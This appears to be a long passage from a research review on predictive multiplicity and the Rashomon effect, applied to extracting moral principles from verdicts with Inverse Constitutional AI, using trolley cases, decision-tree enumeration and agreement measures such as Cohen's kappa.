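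The news organisation ProPublica compiled one of the eight datasets, with 5,380 records, to examine a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS. The best linear model misclassified 32.7% of the training records. Among models with an error at most one percentage point higher, one reversed 17% of the best model's predictions, and 44% of people had their prediction reversed by at least one model. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets at the same margin. In the COMPAS data on violent offences, it was much higher for African-Americans (72.9%) than for white people (37.2%).

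The researchers also tried a method that took less computation, fitting 1,100 models with standard software at different settings. On the same COMPAS records, this gave an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44% and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. A convenient sample of good models can show that predictions depend on the choice of model, but it can't rule that out.

More data will not always leave a single best model. In a toy example from the same paper, the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, a rule that no linear model can express. The four best linear models each get three of the four kinds of case right, and any two of them disagree on half the cases, however much data is added.

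### Models that differ only in their random seed

In deep learning, rival models arise without anyone searching for them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To detect this, they trained models that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights. They then gave the models stress tests, with inputs designed to reveal differences that an ordinary test would miss.

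In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

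In another experiment, the researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and then adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 models matched human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Models with nearly the same accuracy therefore relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

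D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which models do better on the training data by using the wrong feature. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A classifier trained on photographs of those lesions will do better if it uses the marks, but the marks will be missing when the classifier has to make the diagnosis itself. All models trained on such photographs should share this defect. When identically trained models have different defects, the problem is underspecification, because the data don't determine which model to choose. The five trolley verdicts also have this problem, since the means rule and the contact rule fit them equally well.

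Later work both qualified and supported these findings. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that most of the variation in ordinary test scores between seeds depends on which images happen to be in the test set. The networks in the top quarter on one half of the images were on average only 0.02 percentage points better than the rest on the other half. The adapted version of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues used was an exception, with real differences in accuracy between runs on one task. Jordan also confirmed that variation grows when the test data differ from the training data, but could not explain why. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 points for sketches.

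Individual predictions may vary between models even when overall accuracy is stable. Jordan trained 60,000 networks in the same way, and 36% of them classified one image correctly. Repeated extractions could likewise fit a list of moral verdicts equally well and still disagree about the trapdoor.

The reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers show similar variation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary data. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of those answers may have been almost equally good, so this does not show how serious the disagreements were. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preferences gave different scores to identical answers. The differences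 were more than a constant added to a model's scores, which would not affect how it ranked the answers.

### Listing every good decision tree

Changing the seed gives only a haphazard sample of the good models. For some simple kinds of model, a program can list them all. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to do so for decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by one yes-or-no feature at a time until each case reaches a leaf, which assigns a prediction. The score of a tree is

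score = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty for size and lower scores are better. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score.

With 20 features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees that use up to four features in a row, too many to check individually. TreeFARMS instead builds trees from the top and tracks the errors in finished leaves. Adding to the tree elsewhere can't undo those errors, so once they and the size penalty together exceed the threshold, the program discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. It also counts errors that no tree could avoid, such as when two cases have identical features but opposite labels.

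The five trolley verdicts are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose the features are again death as a means, bodily contact, and saving more people than the act kills. Let λ be 0.05 and ε be 0.1. The best trees reproduce all five verdicts with three leaves, so they score 0.15, and the threshold is 0.165. Any tree with a leaf that permits every use of a death as a means gets the footbridge and organ cases wrong. These two errors alone add 0.4 to its score, so the search can skip all such trees. Only four trees are within the threshold.

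| First split | Second split | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Death as a means: wrong | Otherwise, permissible if it saves more than it kills | Means rule |
| Saves no more than it kills: wrong | Otherwise, permissible if no death is a means | Means rule |
| Bodily contact: wrong | Otherwise, permissible if it saves more than it kills | Contact rule |
| Saves no more than it kills: wrong | Otherwise, permissible if there is no bodily contact | Contact rule |

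The four trees express only two principles, because the order of the splits doesn't affect the verdicts. Such duplicates are common. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) found that a Rashomon set for the COMPAS data contained 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 that differed in their predictions. They convert each tree into a simplified logical formula and prove that two trees always make the same predictions if and only if their formulas match. This provides a mechanical test of extensional equivalence for rules about a fixed list of features. Without it, a count of trees would give extra weight to principles that have many equivalent forms.

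A complete list also shows what all the good models have in common. Xin and colleagues calculate the range of each feature's importance across the whole set. In the trolley example, all four trees depend on whether the act saves more people than it kills. Two don't use contact, and the other two don't use whether the death is a means. So among rules of this type, the verdicts support the claim that numbers matter, but not the claim that contact does.

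Rivals can also give the same verdict for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of multiplicity that measures based only on predictions don't detect. For instance, the means and contact rules both condemn pushing the man, but someone explaining to him why pushing him is wrong would have to choose between them.

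The list omits some important rules. The double ban on killing as a means and killing by contact is missing because its tree needs a fourth leaf and so scores 0.20. It would qualify if ε were at least one third, but a program might still miss it. PRAXIS, a faster program described in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), skips any split that leaves one side without data, and none of the five verdicts is about a killing by contact in which the death is not a means. PRAXIS would miss the weighing rule for the same reason. Even if someone recorded whether each act saves more than ten times as many people as it kills, the answer would be no for all five acts, so PRAXIS would never split on that feature.

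A list that looks complete can therefore omit rivals that differ only on unjudged kinds of case. One remedy is to add an unjudged case to the data, first as permissible and then as wrong, and run the program each time. If both runs find trees that reproduce all the real verdicts, those verdicts do not determine whether the new case is permissible or wrong.

Even with these gaps, systematic search finds far more rivals than sampling. On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, random sampling found 488 distinct trees, and other methods found about 20,000, most of them not good enough to be in the Rashomon set. The COMPAS data can yield as many as 10^12 good trees, too many to store one by one.

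Newer programs make the method more practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that a user can stop at any time, keeping the trees found so far. PRAXIS usually finds almost the whole set and uses orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier programs. *ArborEnum* (2026) accepts numerical features directly, so a researcher coding moral cases could enter the number of lives at stake without first choosing cut-offs.

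### When the principles are sentences

No comparable program exists for principles written in English. TreeFARMS can discard a partial tree because later additions leave its finished leaves unchanged, but later words in a sentence can change what the earlier ones imply. For example, "Never use a person's death as a means" may continue "unless doing so saves a thousand people", which reverses some of the verdicts. A program would therefore have to test complete texts, and there are far too many of them.

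There is also no general procedure for deciding whether two texts express the same principle. One can only apply both to a sample of cases and compare the verdicts, which depend partly on the executor. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes "prompt multiplicity" in language models, where differently structured prompts give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The researchers adapted the ambiguity measure to multiple-choice questions but left free-form answers aside as a harder problem. If two constitutions seem to disagree about a case, the cause may be the wording of the executor's instructions, so it is worth applying each constitution with several prompts.

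Ambiguity and discrepancy are easy to apply to constitutions, because calculating them requires only verdicts. Someone with ten constitutions that fit equally well can calculate both on any list of unjudged cases. The results will be lower bounds, since ten constitutions are a tiny sample of those that would fit.

Marx and colleagues' method of forcing a reversal could help to find more models that fit equally well. If the baseline condemns pulling the lever in the trapdoor case, one can use the extractor to look for the best-fitting principles that permit it. If these fit as well as the baseline, the case is open. If the extractor finds none that do, this is only weak evidence that none exist, because the extractor, unlike TreeFARMS, does not search exhaustively.

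### Arbitrary decisions or a free choice

Many researchers see multiplicity as a threat to fairness. If one model denies somebody a loan and an equally accurate one would have approved it, the lender can't justify the refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that called this a "crisis of justifiability", and proposes giving up some accuracy to make the models agree more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found the same problem in medicine, where small changes in training altered predictions for individual patients even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

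Others propose disclosing how much the models disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests telling organisations that use an AI system in the European Union how much rival models conflict about particular people. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting multiplicity as routinely as test error. They add that an organisation might then use the favourable prediction for anyone the models disagree about, or decide not to use a model at all.

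Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, welcome multiplicity because it lets people choose a model that is also simple, fair or consistent with expert knowledge. They compared seven methods of predicting loan defaults and found average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A readable decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that accuracy and simplicity usually don't conflict for noisy data in tables, because so many models fit such data well that some are likely to be simple. Breiman had thought that the two generally conflict. Moral verdicts coded by features are also noisy data in tables, so a short principle may often fit them about as well as a complicated one.

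D'Amour and colleagues also show that a model can be just as accurate without an unwanted feature. One of their models predicted kidney injury from hospital records and relied partly on the time of day. A version trained without the time stamps was equally accurate on ordinary test data. Similarly, somebody who thinks bodily contact is morally irrelevant can prevent the extractor from using it, and the means rule will still reproduce all five verdicts.

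But equally good models can be expected to do equally well only on cases like those already judged. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard assurance about such models, like the guarantee on sample size, assumes that new data come from the same source as the old. Adding another criterion may not settle the choice. When Marx and colleagues selected COMPAS models for equal accuracy across ethnic groups, 102 competing models still met the standard.

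Breiman suggested combining many models instead of choosing one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that many different combinations may also fit well, which would leave the problem of choosing among them. For example, a majority vote among the means, contact and weighing rules condemns both pulling the trapdoor lever and pushing a man to save a thousand. If the rule that counts a death by contact as ten deaths also gets a vote, both cases end in a tie.

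## Running the extraction several times and measuring agreement

We cannot list every set of English principles that fits a given list of verdicts, but we can run an extraction more than once and compare the results. An *extraction run* is one complete pass of the procedure, from the list of verdicts to a finished set of principles. When two runs produce principles that fit the original verdicts equally well but imply different verdicts on a new case, the original verdicts do not determine how to judge that case.

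### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced an extraction method that several later papers build on. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write the principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, works backwards. It starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred in each pair, and it looks for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

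agreement(p, p_M(c)),

where p stands for the recorded preferences and p_M(c) for the preferences that a model M expresses when it follows c. The method has five steps.

1. The extractor looks at one pair of answers at a time and proposes short rules that would explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and sorts the rules into a preset number of clusters.
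3. The program picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the others.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the preferences, and rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

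An executor can then use the finished constitution to choose between answers, including new ones.

The trolley verdicts show how much the constitution can depend on chance and settings. Suppose the extractor proposes "never use a person's death as a means", "never kill by bodily contact" and "save the greater number". Both bans are about killing, so they may land in the same cluster. The random pick in step 3 then decides which of them enters the constitution. If they land in different clusters, each ban scores 2, because it applies to the footbridge and organ cases and matches both verdicts. Saving the greater number applies to all five cases but contradicts two of the verdicts, so it scores 1. With a cap of two principles, the filter would keep both bans and drop the only principle that applies to the diverted trolleys and the flood.

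The 10% cut matters more for longer lists. If a ban on using a death as a means applied to nine out of 100 verdicts, the filter would drop it even if it got all nine right. The ranking also favours broad principles. A principle that applies to 90 cases and gets 54 right scores 18, while one that applies to 12 and gets them all right scores 12.

Rare principles may be the ones people care about most. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) found words related to fairness in 0.7% of the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, but in 11.5% of people's general statements about how AI should behave. A chatbot that already treats people fairly gives them few occasions to mention fairness when they compare its answers.

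The prompts are another setting. Findeis and colleagues use two by default, one of them designed to draw out rules that select bad answers. They also limit each rule to ten words, which leaves little room for exceptions. Using a single neutral prompt instead lowered accuracy in all four of their tests. The largest drop, from 84% to 63%, was on data whose labels reversed ordinary preferences.

They chose the cap of five after an experiment on artificial data with three known rules, such as preferring stories about cats to stories about dogs. Constitutions with one principle reproduced 52% of the preferences, those with three reproduced 75%, those with five 87%, and those with ten 90%. Someone extracting principles from real moral verdicts can't set the cap this way, because they don't know how many principles there are.

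### What changes from run to run

Findeis and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with six random seeds and printed the best, median and worst constitutions. On the artificial data, where every run used the same 30 pairs, accuracy ranged from 73% to 97%. One of the known rules was to prefer lemon ice cream to raspberry. The best constitution named lemon, but the worst included a principle in favour of mentioning "a specific flavor (lemon, raspberry)", which doesn't rank one above the other.

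Runs with equal scores are better evidence of underdetermination, because a low score may simply mean that a run went badly. In one experiment, researchers ran the extraction six times on the choices of a single user of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each run produced a constitution of three principles. Five of the constitutions matched 11 of the user's 12 choices, and the sixth matched all 12. The median and worst constitutions, which fit equally well, both favour clear explanations and explaining a joke's pun. But the median one also favours accuracy about the history of the Beatles, while the worst favours references to specific scenes or characters. Either addition could change a verdict on a new pair of answers.

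In the same experiment, the executor, GPT-4o, matched 10 of the 12 choices without a constitution. The constitution therefore improved the total by only one choice in five of the six runs.

Runs sometimes converge. PRISM is a dataset in which 1,396 people from many backgrounds rated chatbot conversations, often on controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues examined two groups from different regions. All three constitutions printed for one group favour concise answers without repetition. Those for the other group range from asking about the user's preferences to emphasising "freshness and deliciousness". The constitutions raised accuracy from 58% to 77% in the consistent group and from 57% to 61% in the other. Runs may plausibly agree most when the data contain a strong pattern, but two groups are too few to establish this.

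Runs can also disagree because they used different data. In the experiments on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons of chatbot answers, each seed selected a new training sample of 65 comparisons. Principles that favour wordy or redundant answers appeared in three of the six constitutions, but this variation might be due to the choice of sample as much as to chance within the method.

Findeis and colleagues say that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique, and connect this with Breiman's Rashomon effect. They also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a group's preferences supports a prejudice. Bell and colleagues consider non-uniqueness an inherent limitation of inferring principles from preferences. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase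 in English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for context. An annotator preferred the second answer. An extractor might infer that the annotator likes detail, but the annotator wrote that the first answer sounded dismissive.

### Six models on three datasets

In the most thorough comparison so far, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) ran ICAI with six language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, for a total of 18 combinations. Each constitution had 30 principles. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may differ for newer models.

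They separate three jobs that ICAI can give to the same model. A *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* decides which answer each principle favours, if any, and an *executor* combines these decisions into a final choice. The discoverer is the extractor in the ICAI algorithm.

Two of the constitutions from PRISM show why accuracy is a poor guide to content. The one from DeepSeek v3.1 led to the preferred answer in 65.7% of 400 test comparisons and the one from GPT-4o-mini in 66.0%, a difference of about one comparison. DeepSeek's principles favour answers that show understanding of the user's concern, consider personal relationships and stay in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favour answers that invite the user to say more, give practical advice about cash flow and avoid mentioning earlier recipe failures.

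Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the accuracies were close, so it shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. Many of the principles were also very narrow. Half of DeepSeek's applied to no more than about 2% of the training comparisons, and half of GPT-4o-mini's to no more than about 7%. Principles this narrow can't account for most of the accuracy by themselves.

The content of a constitution can vary even when the model and the pool of candidate principles stay the same. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the 30 principles. Ranking candidates by how well each performed on its own tended to select near-duplicates, while adding whichever candidate most improved a majority vote gave a more varied list. When a language model applied the constitutions, average test accuracy was 64.1% for the repetitive ones and 64.5% for the varied ones.

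### How much equal accuracy leaves open

The PRISM constitutions differ in wording, but they might still choose the same answers. Their accuracies can't settle this, as a short calculation shows. Let a and b be the accuracies of two constitutions, and let x be the share of comparisons that both get right. Only the first is right in a − x of the comparisons, and only the second in b − x, so both are wrong in 1 − a − b + x. There are only two possible answers, which means that two constitutions that are both wrong must agree. Adding the cases where both are right to those where both are wrong gives

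agreement = 1 − a − b + 2x.

The overlap x is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller accuracy. When both accuracies are above one half, agreement therefore lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%, the range is 31.7% to 99.7%. If the errors are independent, x = ab, and the constitutions agree 55% of the time.

| Accuracy of both constitutions | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
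|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% |
| 66% | 32% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% |

Two constitutions that are each 66% accurate could give opposite answers to most questions or the same answer to all of them. If each is 95% accurate, they can disagree on at most one case in ten. Clifford and colleagues show that the two PRISM constitutions were worded differently and report the accuracy of each, but they don't report how often the two agreed, so we can't tell how much their verdicts differed.

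Principles can also fit the given verdicts better than they predict new ones. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments with unrefined principles and a majority vote, average accuracy fell from 69.5% on the comparisons used to choose the principles to 60.7% on new ones. Researchers should therefore measure agreement between runs on cases that none of the runs used.

### Why the executor must stay the same

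In the PRISM example, each model also interpreted the constitution it had produced. If the two models had disagreed on a test comparison, the cause could have been a difference in the principles or in how the models interpreted them. To find out whether the principles differ, the same model has to interpret both constitutions.

A constitution can leave a case open even when its wording is fixed. Suppose it contains the three earlier trolley principles: never use a death as a means, never kill by bodily contact, and save the greater number. A majority vote among the principles that apply reproduces all five verdicts. The two bans outvote the third principle in the footbridge and organ cases, and only the third principle applies in the other three cases. A *priority vote*, which follows the applicable principle with the best record, also reproduces all five, because each ban matches the verdict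 in every case where it applies.

These executors give different results in the trapdoor case. The means principle forbids pulling the lever, the principle of saving the greater number permits it, and the contact principle doesn't apply. The act is wrong under the priority vote, but the majority vote is a tie. The text and its fit are the same under both executors, and the person's verdicts never showed how to combine the principles.

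Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters by giving the same principles to several executors. One was a language model that received the whole constitution and chose an answer. The others combined the annotator's results by majority vote, by priority vote or with decision trees learned from the data. The researchers also tested ICAI+, a refined version of ICAI that discards weak principles early and has the discoverer rewrite middling ones based on where they succeed and fail.

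| Executors | Agreement with original principles | Agreement with refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Model judge and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Model judge and decision tree | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Priority vote and decision tree | 83.6% | 95.5% |

With the original principles, replacing the model judge with a majority vote changed about 27% of the choices. Average accuracy was 64.5% for the judge and 60.7% for the vote. By the formula above, both were right in about 49% of comparisons and both wrong in 24%, while the judge alone was right in 15% and the vote alone in 11%. Their accuracies differed by only about four points despite this much disagreement because the judge was right in only 57% of the comparisons where they disagreed.

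Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge does better because it fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. Their results after refinement support this, since with clearer principles the majority vote rose to 64.6%, almost level with the judge's 65.5%, and the two agreed more often. The improvement in agreement is somewhat uncertain because each average has a 95% interval of about four points either way. Many refined principles also contain exceptions beginning with "unless" or "except when", as particularists would expect.

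The decision trees resemble the priority vote because a small tree can't reproduce a majority vote among many principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that, when d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, or 16,384 leaves for 29 principles. A small tree tends to apply a few principles in order instead, so a researcher who chooses a short tree because it is easy to read also favors settling moral conflicts by priority over settling them by majority.

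Models can also disagree about how a principle applies. All six models applied the same sample of principles to the same comparisons. For unrefined principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle was relevant. When both considered it relevant, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its results table lists that figure for refined principles.) A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on relevance and 80.5% on the favoured answer.

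Clifford and colleagues conclude that the models interpret principles differently, and the gap between 72.2% agreement across models and 80.5% agreement when a model repeats its own work supports them. But a model still changes its choice about one time in five between runs, even with the randomness of its output set to the minimum. Noise of that size could account for most of the disagreement between models. A researcher who doesn't repeat a run of the same constitution on the same executor could easily mistake this noise for a difference between principles.

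Some executors give more consistent verdicts than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a model's verdicts on the same moral scenario varied over repeated trials, on a scale from 0 (the verdict never changed) to 1 (the verdicts were spread evenly over all the options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 0.055, and DeepSeek 0.157. A consistent executor makes real differences between constitutions easier to see, but it may misinterpret a principle the same way every time, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second executor.

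### Measuring agreement

Researchers can compare two constitutions by matching principles with similar meanings, using either embeddings or a language model's ratings. This is quick and shows what the runs have in common, but the scores need calibration. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) created artificial data from five known principles and had a model rate extracted constitutions against the true one on a scale from 1 to 10. The true constitution scored only 5.8 when the model compared it with itself, and an unrelated one scored 2.2. ICAI's score of 5.0 is therefore 78% of the way from the unrelated constitution's score to the true one's, although it looks mediocre on the nominal scale.

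Requiring two methods to agree reduces false alarms. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and language models list for moral dilemmas. It counts a consideration as missing from one side only if both the embeddings and a model judge indicate that only the other side listed it.

Applying both constitutions to the same new cases, with the same executor, and counting how often the verdicts agree is a more direct test than comparing their wording. Two constitutions with similar wording can still give different verdicts, because a single added exception can reverse some of them. A utilitarian principle and its Kantianized counterpart would be worded very differently but agree about every case.

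Measured agreement depends on the cases used. Bell and colleagues trained one copy of the language model Mistral-7B on an ICAI constitution and another on a constitution that also drew on people's reasons and general values. The copies scored within half a percentage point of each other overall on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, 37% of the ICAI model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the other's. The second constitution drew on extra data, so the two are not alternative extractions from the same preferences, but the experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss an important difference.

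The raw share of matching verdicts can also be high by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two judges who give each verdict as often as these do, but at random, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In pairwise comparisons where each answer wins about half the time, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 50%. The 72.2% agreement between different models then gives a kappa of 0.44, and the 80.5% agreement within one model gives 0.61.

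Moral verdicts are often lopsided. Suppose two principle sets each condemn 90% of the acts on a list. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the acts by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.44. Now suppose each set permits two acts out of 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the acts, yet kappa is slightly below zero because they never permit the same act. If the extraction is meant to find out when killing is permissible, kappa is the better summary. If most future cases will resemble the 96 acts that both sets condemn, the raw share may matter more. It is best to report both, along with the cases on which the sets disagree.

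### Better extractions and remaining rivals

Several researchers have tried to make ICAI less dependent on chance. Henneking and Beger noticed that its principles were often too specific, such as one about a user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompts to encourage general principles, and they chose the principle closest to each cluster's centre instead of a random one. In another version, they grouped pairs of answers by how the two answers differed in content, style and sentiment, and gave the extractor three related pairs at once.

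| Data | Original ICAI | General prompts and central principles | Grouped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Unfiltered comparisons about harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The changes helped when one answer was clearly better but made almost no difference on the unfiltered data, where Henneking and Beger say even people struggle to guess which answer the annotator preferred.

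Replacing a random pick with a fixed rule should make repeated runs more alike, but it doesn't reduce the number of constitutions that fit the person's verdicts. If the means and contact principles share a cluster, the rule will always select the one nearer the centre. The runs will then agree, but the verdicts will support that principle no better than before. For finding rivals, it would be better to keep the random pick or extract a constitution from each of the leading candidates in a cluster.

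The order of the steps also matters. In the MIT thesis *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Kostolansky (2024) grouped preference pairs first and then looked for a principle behind each group. The groups followed conversation topics instead of preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution. Applied to the trolley verdicts, this approach might group the organ case with other hospital cases and the footbridge case with other railway cases, which would hide what the two have in common.

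*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) aims to broaden the range of proposed principles. ICAI's extractor explains each choice in a single pass, while in this method several personas debate the choice and the program derives principles from all their competing rationales. The method was tested on preferences about creative work, with both language models and decision trees as executors. On average it predicted preferences better than the earlier methods tested, and language models preferred its constitutions. The models' approval is weak evidence that the principles are the ones behind people's choices. The debate could be more useful for finding rival constitutions, because a researcher could extract a separate one from each persona's rationales instead of merging them.

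### Repeated extraction from moral verdicts

All these datasets record which chatbot answer somebody preferred, and many of the principles concern style. No published study appears to have run an extraction repeatedly on a list of moral verdicts and measured how far the results agree. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* collects repeated verdicts but does not extract principles from them. The rates that Clifford and colleagues found may not carry over to moral verdicts. Verdicts on clear moral cases could be less noisy than preferences between two decent answers, which would raise accuracy and limit how far the extractions could disagree. But short lists of philosophers' cases, like the five trolley verdicts, are easy to fit perfectly with several different sets of principles.

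A researcher could keep the verdicts and the executor fixed, change the seed, prompt and extractor one at a time, and compare the resulting principles on a shared set of unjudged cases. Such a study would be cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the model calls for all the results in their paper cost about $250.

Suppose ten runs on the trolley verdicts produced the means rule six times, the contact rule three times and the weighing rule once. In the trapdoor case, pulling the lever would be wrong under the rules from seven runs, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs would agree, or 53%. Agreement would be higher on pushing a man to save a thousand. That would be wrong under the rules from nine runs, so 36 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 80%.

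The six runs show how often this extractor proposes the means rule with these settings, not that the rule has a 60% chance of being the person's principle. The extractor may propose the rule because it is common in the philosophy it learned from. Agreement among runs is evidence about the person only if the extractor would have proposed a different rule for someone with a different principle. A researcher can test this by generating artificial verdicts from the contact rule, including a trapdoor case, and checking whether the extractor recovers that rule.

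If an extractor produces a particular rival principle in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it in ten runs is 0.9^10, or 35%, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. More runs won't help if the extractor never proposes the principle, so a few runs with different extractors and prompts may reveal more than many runs with the same ones.

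## Testing whether extracted principles carry the language model's own values

Extraction runs may agree because of the language model's own values rather than the person's verdicts. The extractor most readily words a principle in ways that are common in the text it learned from. It would more readily produce "never use a person merely as a means", which moral philosophers have defended for more than two centuries, than "never kill by bodily contact", which hardly anyone defends. The extractor also usually has to keep its list short, so familiar values such as honesty and care can fill the list before anything unusual appears. The model's values can also enter later, when the executor decides what a vague principle requires. If a constitution contains only "respect people", the verdict on the trapdoor depends on what the executor counts as respect.

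In their usual prompt, Findeis and colleagues tell the executor model to choose at random when no rule applies, yet they expect it to fill such gaps from what it has learned about human preferences. For individual users, whose preferences may differ only slightly, they added a warning that the executor should not follow its own opinion.

### Readiness to propose a principle as a prior

Bayes' rule describes how the extractor's defaults affect the result. For two principles A and B,

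P(A | verdicts) / P(B | verdicts) = [P(verdicts | A) / P(verdicts | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right measures how much better A predicts the verdicts than B does, and the second is the ratio of their priors. An extractor doesn't have to calculate either ratio, but its tendency to write one principle rather than another has the same effect as a prior.

Suppose an extractor proposes the means rule nine times as often as the contact rule. Both rules reproduce all five trolley verdicts, so the first ratio is 1 and the odds stay at nine to one. A single extraction that returns one of these two rules will return the means rule 90% of the time, even if the person who gave the verdicts holds the contact rule.

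Suppose the person says that pulling the trapdoor lever is permissible, as the contact rule implies. If people misjudge 5% of cases, this verdict is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the contact rule as under the means rule. The odds become 19 to 9 in favour of the contact rule, a probability of 68%. A second, independent verdict like this raises it to about 98%. With an error rate of 30%, it would take three such verdicts to make the contact rule the more probable one. If the extractor never proposes the contact rule, the rule's prior is effectively zero, and no number of verdicts can raise its probability.

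In ICAI, how readily the extractor proposes a principle matters most when similar principles share a cluster. If a cluster contains nine versions of the means ban and one contact ban, a random pick will be a means ban 90% of the time. If the two bans are in separate clusters, both go on to the testing step, where it no longer matters how often the extractor proposed them.

### Verdicts that oppose the model's preferences

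Findeis and colleagues tested whether preference labels could overcome a model's defaults. They made artificial data on cats and ice cream, topics on which they expected models to be neutral. They also made 30 pairs of answers with labels that favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a copy of those pairs with every label reversed. Finally, they reversed the labels in AlpacaEval. The table shows how often a judge matched the labels with and without an extracted constitution.

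| Labels | Judge | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, neutral | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Artificial, ordinary | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Artificial, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval reversed, 65 test pairs | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
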